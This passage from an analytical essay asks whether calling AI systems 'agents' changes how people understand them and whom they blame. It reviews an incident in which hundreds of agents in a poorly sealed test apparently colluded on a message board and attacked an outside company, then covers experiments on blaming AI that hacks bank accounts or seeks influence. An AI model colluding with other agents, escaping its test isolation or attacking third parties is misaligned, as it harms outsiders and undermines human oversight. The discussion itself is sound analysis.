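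A multi-agent researcher would call this collusion. The agents averaged nearly 60 messages each, which suggests that their exchanges on the board mattered at least as much as the traits of any single agent. Someone who tested one agent alone would not have seen the collusion. But messages can spread any plan, good or bad, and the multi-agent description doesn't explain why this plan appealed to so many agents. Existing measures of goal-directedness also handle this kind of case worst, for the reason Rajcic and Søgaard's two mice illustrate.

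Finally, one can describe each agent as a tool loop in a faulty test, where agents that were supposed to be isolated could reach one another and an outside company. This explains how the attack was possible and identifies the most urgent repair, which OpenAI would need to make under any of the other descriptions too. Treating it as a complete explanation repeats the mistake of "it's only a loop", because the fault doesn't explain why 700 agents went to the same target.

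The incident is stronger evidence for the first repair than any maze. These were advanced systems working against real obstacles, and they sought information and access as a means to something else. Anyone who still claims that tool loops can't pursue goals has to explain this behavior. But METR's account of their motive doesn't require any goal that extends beyond the test. Citing the attack as proof that companies sell power-seekers would change the meaning of "agent" again, from something that will go too far to finish a task to something that wants power whatever its task.

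### Does the word itself change whom people blame?

People may blame the software if they hear that "AI agents attacked a company", but will probably blame OpenAI if they hear that "OpenAI's test was badly sealed". *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines such judgements in five online studies. British and American participants read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss and how much it was to blame.

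The researchers varied how much the AI chose for itself. In the *low-agency* story, the user told the AI to make money by hacking banks. In the *medium-agency* story, the user asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking. In the *high-agency* story, the AI also chose the goal, deciding to accumulate money to gain influence. The average ratings were as follows.

| Story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
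|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Medium agency | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| High agency | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Carro and Lagnado attribute the pattern to the AI's autonomy, but their evidence is mixed because the low- and medium-agency stories also differ in what the user does. She orders a crime in the first and makes an innocent request in the second. The medium- and high-agency stories are a cleaner comparison because the user is innocent in both. Between those two, the extra autonomy made no significant difference to how far people thought the AI had caused the loss. An AI that had set out to gain power got almost the same ratings as one that had chosen a criminal way to follow an ordinary instruction.

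Another study reversed the roles, with an AI ordering a human to hack. The human who obeyed received an average blame rating of about 87, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed the same order from a human. People apparently expect a person to refuse. In a study that added the AI's developer to the story, participants blamed the user less but judged the AI much as before.

All of these studies test the described behaviour, not the word "agent". Carro and Lagnado say they use "agency" almost interchangeably with autonomy because autonomy is the only part of agency they vary. The remaining study comes closer to testing the word. It divided the AI into a large language model, which interpreted the instruction and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which had access to the necessary resources and made the transfers. In the medium-agency version, participants gave the tool an average rating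 of 78.4 for causing the loss and the language model 68.7. But the tool had a different job as well as a different name, and the researchers suggest that people judged it more harshly because it was closer to the harm.

Dividing the system also lowered the user's rating as a cause, from 50.9 to 25.0, although her request was the same and the banks still lost money. Programmers already use "agent" for the model, the harness or both together. The result suggests that how a company divides up its product in a description could influence how much responsibility people assign to the customer.

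LaCroix and colleagues' fear that the vocabulary shifts blame from companies to software is plausible, but these experiments don't test it. Researchers would have to give everyone the same story and change only the label, so that some participants read about an "AI agent" and others about an "AI program".
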